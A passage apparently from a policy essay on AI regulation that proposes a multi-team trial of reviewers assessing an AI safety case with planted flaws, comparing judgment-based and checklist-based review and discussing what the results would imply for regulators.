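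These changes strengthen the argument for fixed rules on reporting, access, incidents and minimum safeguard tests. They give little support to fixed capability limits, because tests go out of date so quickly, or to a formula for deciding whether a model is safe.

### Several teams, one safety case

The Google DeepMind review had only one team, so it could not show whether another team would have found the same problems. When two reviewers read an older safety case about air traffic, they mostly marked different errors. A trial with several teams would show how far regulators can rely on reviewers of AI safety cases.

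Researchers could plant ten serious flaws in a real safety case, such as a missing threat, an unrepresentative test and an expired assumption. Twelve teams could then review it, with four randomly assigned to use their own judgment, four a fixed checklist and four both. The researchers could compare the teams' findings by sorting them according to published criteria for reviewing arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes several, including whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence and whether an objection defeats the argument.

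At four person-months per review, the trial would take 48 person-months. Reviewers using each method would have 40 chances to find a flaw. That would give the trial about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if reviewers found 40% of flaws with one method and 70% with another. The trial would need more teams if some are much better than others. It should also give other teams a copy with the flaws corrected, to measure how often reviewers reject a sound argument.

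Planted flaws test how well reviewers read an argument, but not whether the reviewers are right about the model. The teams should therefore also predict what outside testers will find over the next six months, and the researchers should compare the predictions with the results.

If the teams using judgment found most of the flaws and agreed about release, regulators would have little reason to prescribe more than the form of the safety case and the reviewers' access. If those teams split evenly on release, a company that could choose its own reviewer would have a good chance of finding a lenient one, and regulators would need firmer minimum tests. But a checklist wouldn't solve the problem if all four teams using it missed the same threat and approved the model.
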